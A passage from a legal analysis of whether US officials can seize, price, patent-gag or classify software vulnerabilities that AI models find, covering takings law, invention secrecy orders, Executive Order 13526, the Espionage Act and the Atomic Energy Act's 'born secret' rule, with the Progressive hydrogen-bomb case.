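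The developer is even further from the crime than Apple was, since it didn't make the phone. The government would have a better argument on burden, because developers search software for flaws every day and sell that service, much as the phone company already used its recording devices, and the government would pay for the computing time. The developer could answer that a flaw in a shared operating system opens every phone that runs it. The California judge tried to limit that risk by tying Apple's software to one device, which can't be done with a flaw.

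The government would probably have the most trouble showing that it needs a particular developer's help, because several companies have capable models and others sell tools for opening phones. The developer could also cite the anti-tasking restriction in the 2015 information-sharing act as a sign that Congress wanted such help to be voluntary. That is weaker evidence than the history of wiretapping law, because the restriction limits only the 2015 act. Even so, a judge who followed Orenstein would probably refuse the order.

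The government would have a stronger case if the developer already knew of a flaw that would open the phone, because handing over its record of the flaw would take a few minutes and require no new search. But the developer would still have no connection to the crime, and complying would give the FBI a way into millions of other people's phones.

The FBI paid for a way into the San Bernardino shooter's iPhone. Senator Dianne Feinstein later put the price at $900,000. The bureau said it hadn't bought the technical details, so it had nothing to submit to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Any agency with the money can do the same if it finds a willing seller. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to report flaws to maintainers, so they probably wouldn't sell.

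### Is a finding property?

The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use, even if the owner won't sell, as long as it pays "just compensation". Trade secrets count as property for this purpose. Justice Blackmun wrote the main Supreme Court opinion on the subject in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data to get permission to sell its pesticides. Federal law let the Environmental Protection Agency use one company's data to evaluate a rival's product, and let it publish some of the data.

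The Court held that the data were property to the extent that Missouri law treated them as trade secrets. Whether the agency had taken them depended largely on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed them over, which varied with the law at the time:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific | No |
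| From then to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality and exclusive use for trade secrets | Yes, if it broke the promise |
| After 30 September 1978 | Only limited protection, on published terms | No |

O'Connor disagreed about the earliest data. She thought publishing it would be a taking, and she wanted the lower court to find out more about what Monsanto had expected before deciding whether the agency could use the data internally.

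A developer that sends a finding to Gold Eagle without a written promise of confidentiality is therefore in a position much like Monsanto's before 1972. The 2015 act helps by preserving the trade-secret rights of companies that share under it. A demand under section 705 of the Defense Production Act comes with a confidentiality rule, but the president can override it, so a developer couldn't count on secrecy. The developer could argue that Monsanto accepted the agency's terms in return for permission to sell pesticides, while a company that answers a subpoena gets nothing for it. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, about raisin growers, gives that argument some support.

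A developer first has to show that its finding is a trade secret, which generally means information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An exploit broker's stock easily qualifies. Anthropic's backlog is a harder case, because the company guards its findings but plans to give them away, and much of what it gains from them comes from publishing. Sharing the 20 flaws in commercial software with the software's makers under embargo shouldn't destroy the secrecy. The details of the 15 flaws in customers' code are more likely to be the customers' secrets than the developer's.

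### Authority to take, and the right to payment

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, but it doesn't give the president the power to take it. As in the steel seizure case, that power has to come from elsewhere. Title II of the original Defense Production Act once let the government requisition materials, property and facilities for national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. Congress let the title lapse on 30 June 1953 (Congressional Research Service, 2025), and the U.S. Code's *Defense Production Act of 1950* lists it as repealed.

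The Defense Production Act gives the government less control over firms than it did in 1951, which some accounts of the February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon obscured. The UnPopulist's *The Department of Defense Threatens to Appropriate an AI Company* quotes a Washington Post report that Defense Secretary Hegseth had threatened to force the company to share its technology, and describes the act as a way for the government to gain control of firms. The Communications Act still lets the president take over communications facilities in wartime, with payment to their owners, but it covers equipment and stations, not what the owners know. The government would probably need a new law to take a finding.

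If Congress passed a law authorising the government to take vulnerability findings, a developer couldn't block the taking just because the government hadn't paid yet. The Tucker Act lets owners sue the government for money in the Court of Federal Claims, generally within six years. Blackmun wrote that because this remedy was available, the trial court shouldn't have stopped the pesticide agency from using Monsanto's data. The Tucker Act doesn't authorise takings, however. If officials acted without authority from Congress, the developer would do better to ask another court to stop them, because the Court of Federal Claims generally awards compensation only for takings that Congress authorised.

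A separate law, 28 U.S.C. 1498, covers patents and copyrights. If the government uses a patented invention or copies a copyrighted work without permission, the owner can sue for compensation but can't get a court order to stop it. Copyright protects the wording of a report and the code of an exploit, but not the fact that a flaw exists. An agency that copied the report or the code might owe compensation, but one that read the report and wrote its own exploit would probably owe nothing under this law. Section 1498 doesn't give officials the right to demand a copy.

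The government rarely compensates owners for property it seizes as evidence. In 2008 a federal appeals court rejected a claim from a drug distributor whose medicines had expired while prosecutors held them for someone else's trial. If a finding lost its value while the government held it as evidence, a court would probably reject the developer's claim too.

### Pricing one flaw

Suppose a broker would pay $2 million for a flaw while it is secret and nothing once the maker has patched it. Of that sum, $500,000 is for exclusivity, the assurance that nobody else has a copy. Courts usually set compensation at the market value on the day of the taking and ask what the owner lost, not what the government gained. The bill then depends on what officials do next:

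| What officials do | Owed to an owner that planned to sell | Owed to a developer that planned to report the flaw for free |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the finding, keep it secret and leave the owner free to sell | $500,000 | Little or nothing |
| Copy it and forbid the owner to sell or report it | $2 million | Little or nothing |
| Tell the maker, which patches the flaw | $2 million | Little or nothing |

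The government would pay a broker four times as much for a flaw it meant to fix as for one it meant to use quietly for spying. Compensation would hardly restrain officials from taking findings from a company like Anthropic, which wasn't going to sell them. Under the ban, the company's real loss would be the ability to warn anyone, which has no market price.

The government could argue that even the broker's figures are too high. Courts generally exclude any part of a price that comes from the government's own special need for the property, and government agencies are among the main lawful buyers of secret flaws. The Supreme Court also refused in 1952 to make the government pay for oil depots in Manila that the Army had destroyed to keep them from Japanese forces. Officials might compare patching a dangerous flaw to destroying those depots, though the Court was dealing with an invasion.

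The chance of rediscovery would also lower the price. Buyers who think another company's model has an even chance of finding the flaw within a few months will pay much less than they would for one they expect to stay secret for years. A government lawyer would show the judge evidence like Anthropic's rediscovery test.

### Copying a finding, a model or a company's controls

Federal rules let agents keep their copy of a disk after they return the equipment, but the developer still has its own record and can report the flaw immediately. An ordinary warrant doesn't make the developer delete its copies, stop its staff from describing the flaw from memory or stop its models from finding it again, and the government would need all three to become the only holder of the finding.

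Model weights are also files that agents can copy, though running them takes powerful computers and probably some help from the developer's engineers. With a copy, the government could search any code for flaws for as long as it liked, including code the developer had never examined. So officials who wanted a steady supply of flaws would gain far more from the weights than from the 100 findings.

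The developer would have a much stronger claim to compensation for its weights than for its findings, because it guards the weights closely and makes money by selling access to them. Its loss would again depend on how officials used the copy. If one agency ran the model for its own work, the developer might lose little more than that agency's business. If the government published the weights or gave them to a competitor, it could destroy most of the model's commercial value. A judge would struggle to value the loss because developers don't sell the weights of their best models, so there are no comparable sales.

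Taking control of the company would give officials its weights and findings, along with the power to decide what it discloses. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, argues that this might cost far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic is seeking in its stock market listing, because two special shares will control the company. One lets a trust appoint most of the board, and the other gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes. Neither carries a claim on the company's economic value, but Porcaro thinks a court would still make the government pay something for them. He expects shareholders to sue and thinks engineers might leave. The president would probably also need authority from Congress, as he would to take a single finding.

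## Can an invention secrecy order cover a software flaw?

An invention secrecy order can cover a software flaw, but only if someone describes the flaw in a patent application. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid an applicant to disclose an invention, and it lets defence agencies read and use what the application contains. An applicant could therefore give officials knowledge of a flaw and then be barred from sharing it with anyone else.

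AI developers have no obvious reason to seek patents on the flaws they find, because a mistake in somebody else's product isn't an invention. They may well want to patent new methods of finding or fixing flaws, though. If such an application included real, unpatched flaws as examples, a secrecy order could cover those flaws too.

### From filing to secrecy order

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention, generally for 20 years from filing. In return, the inventor must describe it well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, and the US Patent and Trademark Office (the Patent Office) normally publishes the application after 18 months. The government kept some applications secret during both world wars. Congress made these secrecy powers permanent in 1951, and they are now in sections 181 to 188 of the patent title of the U.S. Code.

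Patent Office staff screen new applications against a list of sensitive technologies. The current list is classified, according to Nestor's *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026). The 1971 edition included chemical weapons, but also solar generators and inflatable boats. The government blacked out nearly all of the 2009 edition apart from its headings, one of which is "Computers". *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, a guide by the law firm Sierra IP Law, lists cybersecurity and encryption among the subjects that can lead to a secrecy order.

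Under section 181 of the U.S. patent code, *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Commissioner for Patents shows a private applicant's application to the Defense Department, the Energy Department and other designated defence agencies if the commissioner thinks publication "might" harm national security. Homeland Security has been one of these agencies since 2003. If an agency concludes that publication "would" do harm, the commissioner must issue a secrecy order. When the government has a property interest in the invention, for instance because its own staff made it, the agency's opinion that publication "might" be harmful is enough.

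The Patent Office issues three types of secrecy order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Type 1 is for material that export controls already restrict, and it lets the applicant file in certain friendly countries. Type 2 is for classified material, which the applicant may share with people who have clearance. Type 3, the general order, forbids disclosure to anyone without the commissioner's consent, though an accompanying permit may relax the ban.

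A general order covers the subject matter of the application and any material information about it. The applicant may not disclose this to anyone who didn't know of the invention before the date of the order, including its own employees. It can still discuss the invention with people who already knew and use it in its own work. But a developer under such an order couldn't explain its search method to a newly hired engineer without permission.

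### Renewal, appeal and punishment

An order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed annually without limit. Under Section 181, an order in effect during a national emergency also stays in force until six months after the emergency ends. President Truman's 1950 declaration kept orders in force this way for almost three decades. Dozens of emergencies are in effect today, including the one over malicious cyber activity, but the Patent Office still renews orders annually. The likely reason is that a 1976 law requires presidents who declare an emergency to specify which statutory powers they plan to use.

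To fight an order, the applicant first petitions the commissioner to lift it and, if that fails, has 60 days to appeal to the commerce secretary. Nestor thinks a petition is unlikely to succeed, since applicants may not know why an agency objected. The act doesn't provide for a judge to review the order. Inventors have still sued on constitutional grounds, so patent attorney Hansen's warning in *Your patent sucks* (2026) that applicants can't go to court to have an order lifted is slightly too strong. No court has settled whether the act is constitutional.

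Section 186 applies to anyone, not only the applicant, who knows of a secrecy order and wilfully discloses the invention without permission. The penalty is up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Under section 182 the commissioner can also treat the invention as abandoned, in which case the applicant loses the patent and any claim for compensation.

The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* also controls patent filings abroad. Under section 184, anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence to file a foreign application within six months of filing at home. Once a secrecy order is in force, the agencies that asked for it must agree to any foreign filing. Filing abroad without a licence can forfeit the American patent, and doing so wilfully is a crime. These rules concern patent applications, so a developer doesn't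 need this licence to report a flaw to a software maintainer in Germany.

### How many orders there are

Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* compiles the Patent Office's annual totals up to September 2024. It was produced for the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has long campaigned against excessive secrecy. For the following year, Hansen gives the number of orders in force and the number placed on private inventors. The counts of new and lifted orders come from a weaker source, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an unsigned web article dated earlier than the figures in it, though its counts exactly account for the change in the total.

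| Fiscal year (to 30 September) | In force at the end | New | Lifted | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The last column shows the number of "John Doe" orders, which cover inventions made without government money. Federation of American Scientists (2018) calls them constitutionally suspect because they restrain the speech of private citizens and businesses. These orders were once much more common, and in 1991 private inventors received 506 of 774 new orders.

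An order is very unlikely for any given application. The Patent Office received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025, its director told Congress (Squires, 2026). That works out to one new order for every 4,700 applications, and one John Doe order for every 26,000. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) relays a lower estimate of about 50 orders a year, but recent totals are well above that. Hansen has never had a client receive a secrecy order in more than 25 years of practice.

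The risk of a secrecy order depends on the subject of the application, so the average is a poor guide for software that breaks into other software. Even so, the NSA, the agency with the most obvious interest in such software, sponsored only two of the 674 new orders from fiscal 2020 to 2024, both in 2024. The Navy sponsored 367. The NSA may seldom see an application that worries it, or inventors in its field may have learned to avoid the Patent Office.

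### The cipher orders of 1978

The NSA may be cautious partly because two orders went badly for it. Both covered privately invented ways of scrambling messages, which are closer to software flaws than the missile parts and radar equipment that most orders cover.

In April 1978, the government ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, to keep secret a device he had designed that enciphered data with a stream of hard-to-predict digits. The National Science Foundation had supported his research. The university's chancellor protested publicly that the order violated academic freedom and raised it with the commerce secretary. The government lifted the order in June. By most accounts, the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, blamed a bureaucratic mistake, because the ideas behind the device had already been published.

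Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle, who had no university to support them, had used their own money to build the Phasorphone, a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radios. They received a secrecy order in the same month as Davida. They appealed, went to the press and found support in Congress, and the government lifted the order in October. Inman defended this order as a close decision on which officials had disagreed, and said he had preferred to err on the side of national security.

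The government lifted the two orders for different reasons, and the difference matters for software flaws. It lifted Davida's because the order couldn't protect information that was already public. Nicolai's device was still largely private, but the government lifted that order after an appeal and months of bad publicity. A large AI developer could generate far more publicity than the four Seattle inventors, though the order would limit what the developer could reveal about the invention.

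The Army repeated the Davida mistake in 1987, when it obtained a secrecy order against three Israeli researchers, including Adi Shamir, who had invented a way for people to prove their identity without revealing a secret. The researchers had already lectured on it in several countries, and the government withdrew the order within weeks.

### Why compensation is rare

Section 183 lets an applicant claim compensation from the agency behind the order for the damage the order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. The applicant can claim only once the Patent Office has told them that it would grant the patent if not for the order. If the applicant and the agency can't agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for the rest. A House committee concluded in 1980 that this right was "more illusory than real".

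Budimir and Desanka Damnjanović applied in 2007 to patent a method of protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles by spraying fluid. According to *Breaking Silence* (Rehan, 2026), a self-published but detailed critical history, they received a secrecy order in January 2009, but the Patent Office didn't confirm that the invention deserved a patent until November 2011. Until then, the couple couldn't claim compensation for the nearly three years of secrecy. The Air Force rejected their claim in 2012. They sued in 2014, arguing that the order violated their rights to free speech and property, and the government lifted it in January 2015, before any judge had ruled on those arguments.

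The case then settled. One press account put the payment at $63,000, but Rehan, who dates the settlement to March 2017, describes its terms as confidential. If that figure is right, the couple received less than many inventors would spend on such a lawsuit. Another inventor, James Constant of California, whose radar invention was under a secrecy order from 1969 to 1971, lost his claim in 1982.

The hardest requirement for claimants is proving actual losses, because an order imposed before the product reaches the market leaves no sales to measure and stops the inventor from approaching potential customers. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, asking a court to exclude evidence that would reveal such secrets. It used the privilege in 2026 to defeat a patent and copyright claim over identification software, as reported in Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State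 Secrets Privilege*. That was an ordinary infringement suit, but a section 183 claimant could meet the same obstacle.

Developers who already sold scans using the secret method would have an advantage over the Damnjanovićs, because they could use their accounts to show what the order cost them. If they had meant to disclose an unpatched flaw for free, their loss would again be close to zero.

### Is a flaw an invention?

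Patent law covers processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter. Nobody can patent a software flaw, such as an old version of an operating system crashing when it receives a certain message, because it is a fact about someone else's product. An exploit comes closer to being patentable, since a lawyer could describe it as a series of steps that a computer performs. But the patent would publish those steps, and neither a spy nor an honest researcher would gain much from the right to stop others from performing them.

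Officials can impose secrecy without deciding whether a flaw is patentable. Patent law defines "invention" to include a discovery, and officials screen what an application reveals before anyone decides whether it deserves a patent. An application that consisted of a zero-day and its exploit could therefore draw an order even if an examiner would later have rejected it. The applicant would then be bound by the order but might never gain the right to claim compensation, because the application would never be fit for approval.

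Methods of finding or fixing flaws are more likely to count as patentable inventions. Examples include a new way to make a model trace hostile input through a program, or a technique that tests a patch automatically. Even these may not qualify, because the Supreme Court held in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer doesn't make it patentable. The federal appeals court for patents struck down claims to screening email for viruses in 2016, but in 2018 it upheld claims to a scanner that attached a profile of suspicious behaviour to each downloaded program.

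In October 2025 the Patent Office's director changed the eligibility rules in ways that favor these applications, particularly those for AI inventions, according to Mondaq's *With Patent Enforcement Persistently Uncertain, High-Tech Startups Should Rediscover Trade Secrets*. The article adds that courts still invalidate patents at the same pace, so it advises start-ups to rely on trade secrets. A developer that follows this advice also avoids secrecy orders, but can't stop a rival that independently invents the same method from using it.

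### When the model does the inventing

An AI system cannot be an inventor under American patent law. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, named his system DABUS as the sole inventor on two patent applications, but the appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that an inventor must be a human being. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

In November 2025 the Patent Office replaced its 2024 guidance on inventions made with the help of AI. The 2024 guidance had borrowed a test that courts use to decide whether several people are joint inventors, and asked whether the human had contributed enough compared with the AI. The Patent Office now uses that test only for disputes between humans. The new guidance treats an AI system as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database, and applies the same test as for any other invention. A person must have conceived the invention,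 meaning they formed a definite and complete idea of it in their own mind.

Suppose a developer's engineer tells a model to improve its own search for flaws, and the model devises a technique she hadn't thought of. She would struggle to claim that she conceived it. If she designed the technique and the model wrote the code, she is probably the inventor. Examiners usually accept the inventors an application names, so inventorship may not become an issue until a rival challenges the patent in court.

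Inventorship does not affect whether officials can order secrecy, because they look at the danger of publishing the application. But if nobody conceived the technique, the developer has no right to a patent, and the government could use that as a defence against a claim for compensation.

### What a careful developer can do

The Patent Office can't order a company to file, so the developer decides whether and when the act applies. Nestor notes that since 2013 the law has given inventors more freedom to disclose before filing. An inventor can publish first and apply for an American patent within a year, although publishing first usually forfeits patents in Europe. She regards this freedom as a weakness in the act because the invention may already be public by the time an order arrives. She proposes narrowing the one-year exception for inventions that receive secrecy orders and giving inventors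 better notice of which subjects are sensitive.

The simplest precaution for a developer with a method to patent is to use as examples only flaws that maintainers have already patched. The application still has to explain the method fully, but it doesn't have to include unpatched flaws.

### One application and the 100 findings

None of the 100 findings in the example is currently at risk of a secrecy order, because no patent application describes any of them. Suppose the developer applies for a patent on its search method and uses ten of the 60 open-source flaws to show that the method works. Four months later, the NSA sponsors a general secrecy order on the application.

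If the developer told the maintainers about the ten flaws before the order, they can go on fixing them. The developer can continue to discuss the flaws with them, but it can't warn anyone new or publish its own account when the patches come out. If it hadn't told the maintainers, it would need the commissioner's permission to do so, and the NSA would have to agree. The developer could report the other 50 flaws, which aren't in the application, as long as its reports didn't reveal how the method worked.

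The customers could run the same risk. The equipment maker whose account holds the 15 findings might redesign its water-plant controllers and apply to patent the new design. Patent applications usually begin by explaining what is wrong with older products, which here would mean describing the flaws. A secrecy order on the application could stop the maker from explaining the danger to utilities that still use the old controllers.

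Officials could start the process themselves only for the five flaws that government testers found. An agency could apply to patent a search method its testers had invented, include the five flaws in the application and have the commissioner order secrecy based on the agency's own opinion. It isn't clear that the order would bind a developer that knew of the flaws from its own logs. Section 186 punishes anyone who knowingly breaks an order, but the standard order is addressed to the applicant. Officials could keep the testers' own record secret by classifying it, without a patent application.

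## Can privately found flaws be classified, as nuclear weapon data are?

Officials can't classify a flaw that a private company found on its own, because ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, commissions or controls. They can classify a flaw that federal testers found, or one that an agency bought or paid a developer to find.

Nuclear weapon information is the exception because the Atomic Energy Act makes it secret from the moment anyone creates it. In 1979 a federal judge relied on the act to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Congress could write a similar law for software flaws, but it would probably work much worse, because the people who repair a flaw have to know about it and other researchers can find the same flaw in their own copies of the software.

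### What officials may classify

Classification is an official's decision that government information must stay secret. The president sets the rules, and the current ones are in *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009 and which still appears to be in force.

An official can classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have authority to classify, which the president and agency heads grant in writing. The information must be "owned by, produced by or for," or "under the control of" the US government. It must fall into one of eight categories, one of which covers vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure that matter to national security. The official must conclude that disclosure could damage national security and be able to describe the damage.

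A zero-day in the software that runs power stations easily fits the category, and the damage is easy to describe. But if a private company found the flaw in its own research, the knowledge isn't the government's, so no official can classify it. The order therefore doesn't cover Anthropic's backlog of confirmed but unreported flaws, however dangerous some of them are.

A government contractor that produces information it believes should be secret must protect it and send it to an agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. This clause doesn't cover a contractor's separate private work, because the order defines "information" as knowledge or documents that meet the same ownership test. The clause therefore wouldn't require an AI developer with a Pentagon contract to submit an alarming flaw that its model found in such work. Under the 2006 edition of the government's security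 manual for contractors, information that a company developed outside a classified contract was eligible for classification only if it incorporated classified information the company had already received, or if the government first acquired a proprietary interest in it.

### How a private finding becomes government information

The simplest way for an agency to acquire that interest is to buy the finding. If it buys exclusive rights to an exploit from a broker, it owns the exploit and can classify it the same day. The sale contract would normally require the broker to keep the exploit secret.

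An agency can also commission the search. If the Defense Department pays a developer to look for flaws in a router, the developer produces the results for the government. The contract would specify in advance which results are classified, and the staff doing the work would need security clearances. This could address a weakness in the Defense Production Act, whose priority power doesn't stop a developer from telling others what it finds. A rated order for a scan with classified results would prevent that disclosure, though the developer could object that it doesn't sell scans on those terms.

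A person who receives a security clearance signs a lifelong promise not to reveal classified information, and courts enforce such promises strictly. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without submitting it for review, even though the government accepted for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

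Suppose the NSA tells a cleared engineer at an AI developer that it is using a flaw in a phone's operating system. She can't tell her colleagues. If their model finds the same flaw a week later, they can report it to the phone's maker, because they didn't learn of it from the government. She should stay out of the decision, since anything she says might reveal what the NSA told her.

The law is less clear when a company sends the government a copy of a finding, as it would under Gold Eagle, because the order doesn't define "control". An agency that receives a report controls its own copy, so officials could probably classify that copy, but the company would still control its own record. Officials could also classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals something the separate items don't. Gold Eagle's merged list of flaws might show, for example, that an attacker could combine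 several of them to shut down a regional power grid. Officials could then classify the list, while each company remained free to discuss its own entries.

The order requires officials to choose a date or event that ends the secrecy, normally within ten years and at most 25. For a flaw, the natural event would be the release of a patch. The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide inefficiency, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. These rules are of limited help to a developer, because the order gives outsiders no right to sue. A member of the public can ask an agency to review a classified record for release and appeal a refusal to a government panel, but only people with authorised access can directly challenge a decision to classify.

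### The five flaws that government testers found

In the example of 100 findings, federal employees used a developer's AI model during early access to find five of the flaws. Those five are government information from the start, and an official who can describe the damage from disclosure can classify the testers' report. Some of the testing is already secret, because the White House ordered a classified benchmarking process for AI models in June. An agency might therefore classify which code its testers searched, even if it were willing to let the software's maker learn about the flaw.

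The developer may also have a log of the session. If the access agreement makes the results government property, classification would cover the log, and staff without clearances couldn't keep it. If the agreement leaves the log with the developer, the developer could argue that the government neither owns nor controls it. The agency would answer that the log is a copy of something its employees produced. Executive Order 13526 doesn't settle this dispute, so developers have good reason to address it in the agreement.

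A developer could avoid this dispute by finding the flaws again in its own search of the same code. Those findings would be private, and no official could classify them. The developer would have to show that it hadn't used the log to decide where to look, which would be easiest if it already scanned that software routinely. The testers' copy would still be classified. Under the order, even a leak of identical information doesn't automatically end the secrecy.

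### What the Espionage Act adds

An official or contractor who reveals classified information in violation of Executive Order 13526 can lose a job, a contract or access to secrets. An executive order can't create crimes, so prosecution requires a statute, usually the Espionage Act of 1917.

Section 793 of the criminal code, the act's main provision, is older than the modern classification system and doesn't depend on it. It covers anyone who has information "relating to the national defense", has reason to believe that it could harm the United States or help a foreign country, and wilfully gives it to someone not entitled to receive it. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. The section also applies to people who have never worked for the government. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, never had an American clearance but pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to violate it.

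A broad reading of section 793 would cover a company that published a serious flaw in software the military uses, but courts have read the section more narrowly. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), a federal appeals court reversed the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on American aircraft production. He had compiled the reports from magazines, newspapers and conversations, and Judge Learned Hand saw no crime in passing on information that the armed services had never tried to withhold. By the same reasoning, section 793 should not cover a flaw that a developer's model finds in public code.

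A developer faces more risk once officials tell it that a particular record is classified. If it then published the five test findings from its log, prosecutors could argue that the government was plainly trying to withhold them. Few companies would want to defend their claim to own the log in a criminal trial.

Section 798 covers classified information about codes, cipher equipment and the interception of communications. It could apply to the fact that the NSA is eavesdropping through a certain flaw. A developer that found the flaw independently could still report it to the maker, because its report wouldn't reveal what the NSA was doing. Neither section requires a company to give its findings to the government.

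### Why nuclear data need no official's decision

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition, given in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, excludes only data that officials have declassified or removed from the category.

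The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapon information secret unless an official releases it, whoever created or owns it and even if the government doesn't know it exists. Lawyers therefore call such information "born secret". Under Executive Order 13526, by contrast, information is secret only if an official classifies it.

Publication doesn't necessarily end the secrecy either. The Department of Energy replaced the phrase "public domain" with "open literature" in its revised rules, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), and warned that commenting on published nuclear information can damage national security.

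The department has softened the rule for private citizens. Since 1998, after public interest groups objected, only the energy secretary or the deputy secretary has been able to classify privately generated information, according to Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The official must make the decision in writing and can't delegate it. The department must then announce in the Federal Register that it has made a decision, but it needn't give any details, according to FindLaw's *Can information generated by private entities that is not owned by, produced*. The statute still makes private nuclear information secret automatically, and a regulation can't repeal a statute, but a prosecutor would struggle to convict someone over private information that neither official had classified.

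The Department of Energy has rarely used this power. In June 2001 it announced, in its *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process*, that parts of a laser method for enriching uranium were Restricted Data. Australian scientists had developed the method in 1992, according to FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*. Secrecy News later described this as the only such case, then issued a correction after the department's classification director recalled at least one other, which involved a similar laser technique. The owners of SILEX didn't contest the decision, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen if an owner resisted.

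Under the act, anyone who discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine, according to the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*. Someone who intends that result can get a life sentence. Under the Code's *Receipt of Restricted Data*, current and former federal employees, contractors and licensees can be fined up to $12,500 for knowingly disclosing it to an unauthorised person, whether or not they expect harm.

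The government can also act before any disclosure. Under section 2280 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, the attorney general can ask a court to stop anyone about to violate the Atomic Energy Act. Executive Order 13526 gives the government no comparable power over private publishers.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The government used section 2280 against *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin. In February 1979, Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for the magazine called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". He had worked from unclassified sources. Morland and his editors wanted to show that secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security.

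The managing editor sent the Energy Department a copy on 27 February and asked it to check the technical details. According to the findings in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (W.D. Wis. 1979), officials concluded that much of the article was Restricted Data, and an assistant secretary offered to help rewrite those parts so that the rest could appear. The magazine refused, and its lawyer told the department that it would publish unless a court intervened. The government sued on 8 March, and the next day Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication.

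Both sides then filed affidavits from scientists. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the first atomic bombs, swore for the government that the article described the essential design of thermonuclear weapons and that the public literature didn't reveal it. The magazine's experts replied that the information was already available. Extracts from their affidavits, printed by the magazine in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, include the claims that the basic conceptual secret took up only eleven lines of the manuscript and that many competent scientists could work it out from public documents. One defence affidavit used an article by Bethe as a source. According to EBSCO, the experts agreed that Morland was right about the physics but disagreed about the harm.

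Warren issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He concluded that the article contained ideas vital to the bomb that he couldn't find in public sources. He also gave weight to the skill of assembling scattered facts, and recalled that the physicist G. I. Taylor had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in a magazine. So Morland's combination of facts could be new even if many of the facts were public.

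Warren worried that the article might save a medium-sized country years of pursuing approaches that don't work. He didn't think it would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because the work takes a large industry and many scientists. He noted that French physicists in the 1930s had overlooked a simple point about chain reactions, and nobody noticed for about a year. To the argument that other countries would get the bomb eventually, he answered that time itself can matter. Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test.

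Warren then reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its First Amendment rights, but a later court could correct that, while wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war, which could not be undone. He also saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but Warren thought that case was different, chiefly because it involved no statute like the Atomic Energy Act. He added that the danger would have justified the injunction even without the statute.

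This reasoning is hard to apply to most software flaws. A serious flaw in a hospital system could kill people, but a patch stops the danger from spreading, whereas nobody can withdraw the design of a hydrogen bomb.

### How the case ended

Other people kept finding the same information. In a talk that MPR (1979) recorded in June, Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, said a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter had written a similar article after a week in public libraries, without contact with *The Progressive*. The court order barred Knoll from saying whether the reporter had got it right. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union also found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified it by mistake.

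On 16 September the *Madison Press Connection*, a small newspaper, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of the same design. The government dropped the case the next day. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November, and the government prosecuted nobody.

A federal appeals court had heard arguments days before Hansen's letter appeared, but it dismissed the case without ruling on them. No higher court has since decided whether Congress can make information secret when a private citizen creates it, or whether a new combination of public facts can be Restricted Data. Warren decided only that the government was likely to win, and his opinion doesn't bind other judges. A government lawyer could cite it to defend a similar law for software, but it wouldn't settle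 whether that law was constitutional.

### What a similar law for flaws would say

A "born secret" law for software flaws would need most of the same parts as the nuclear one. The right-hand column shows one way Congress could adapt them.

| Part of the law | Atomic Energy Act | Version for software flaws |
|---|---|---|
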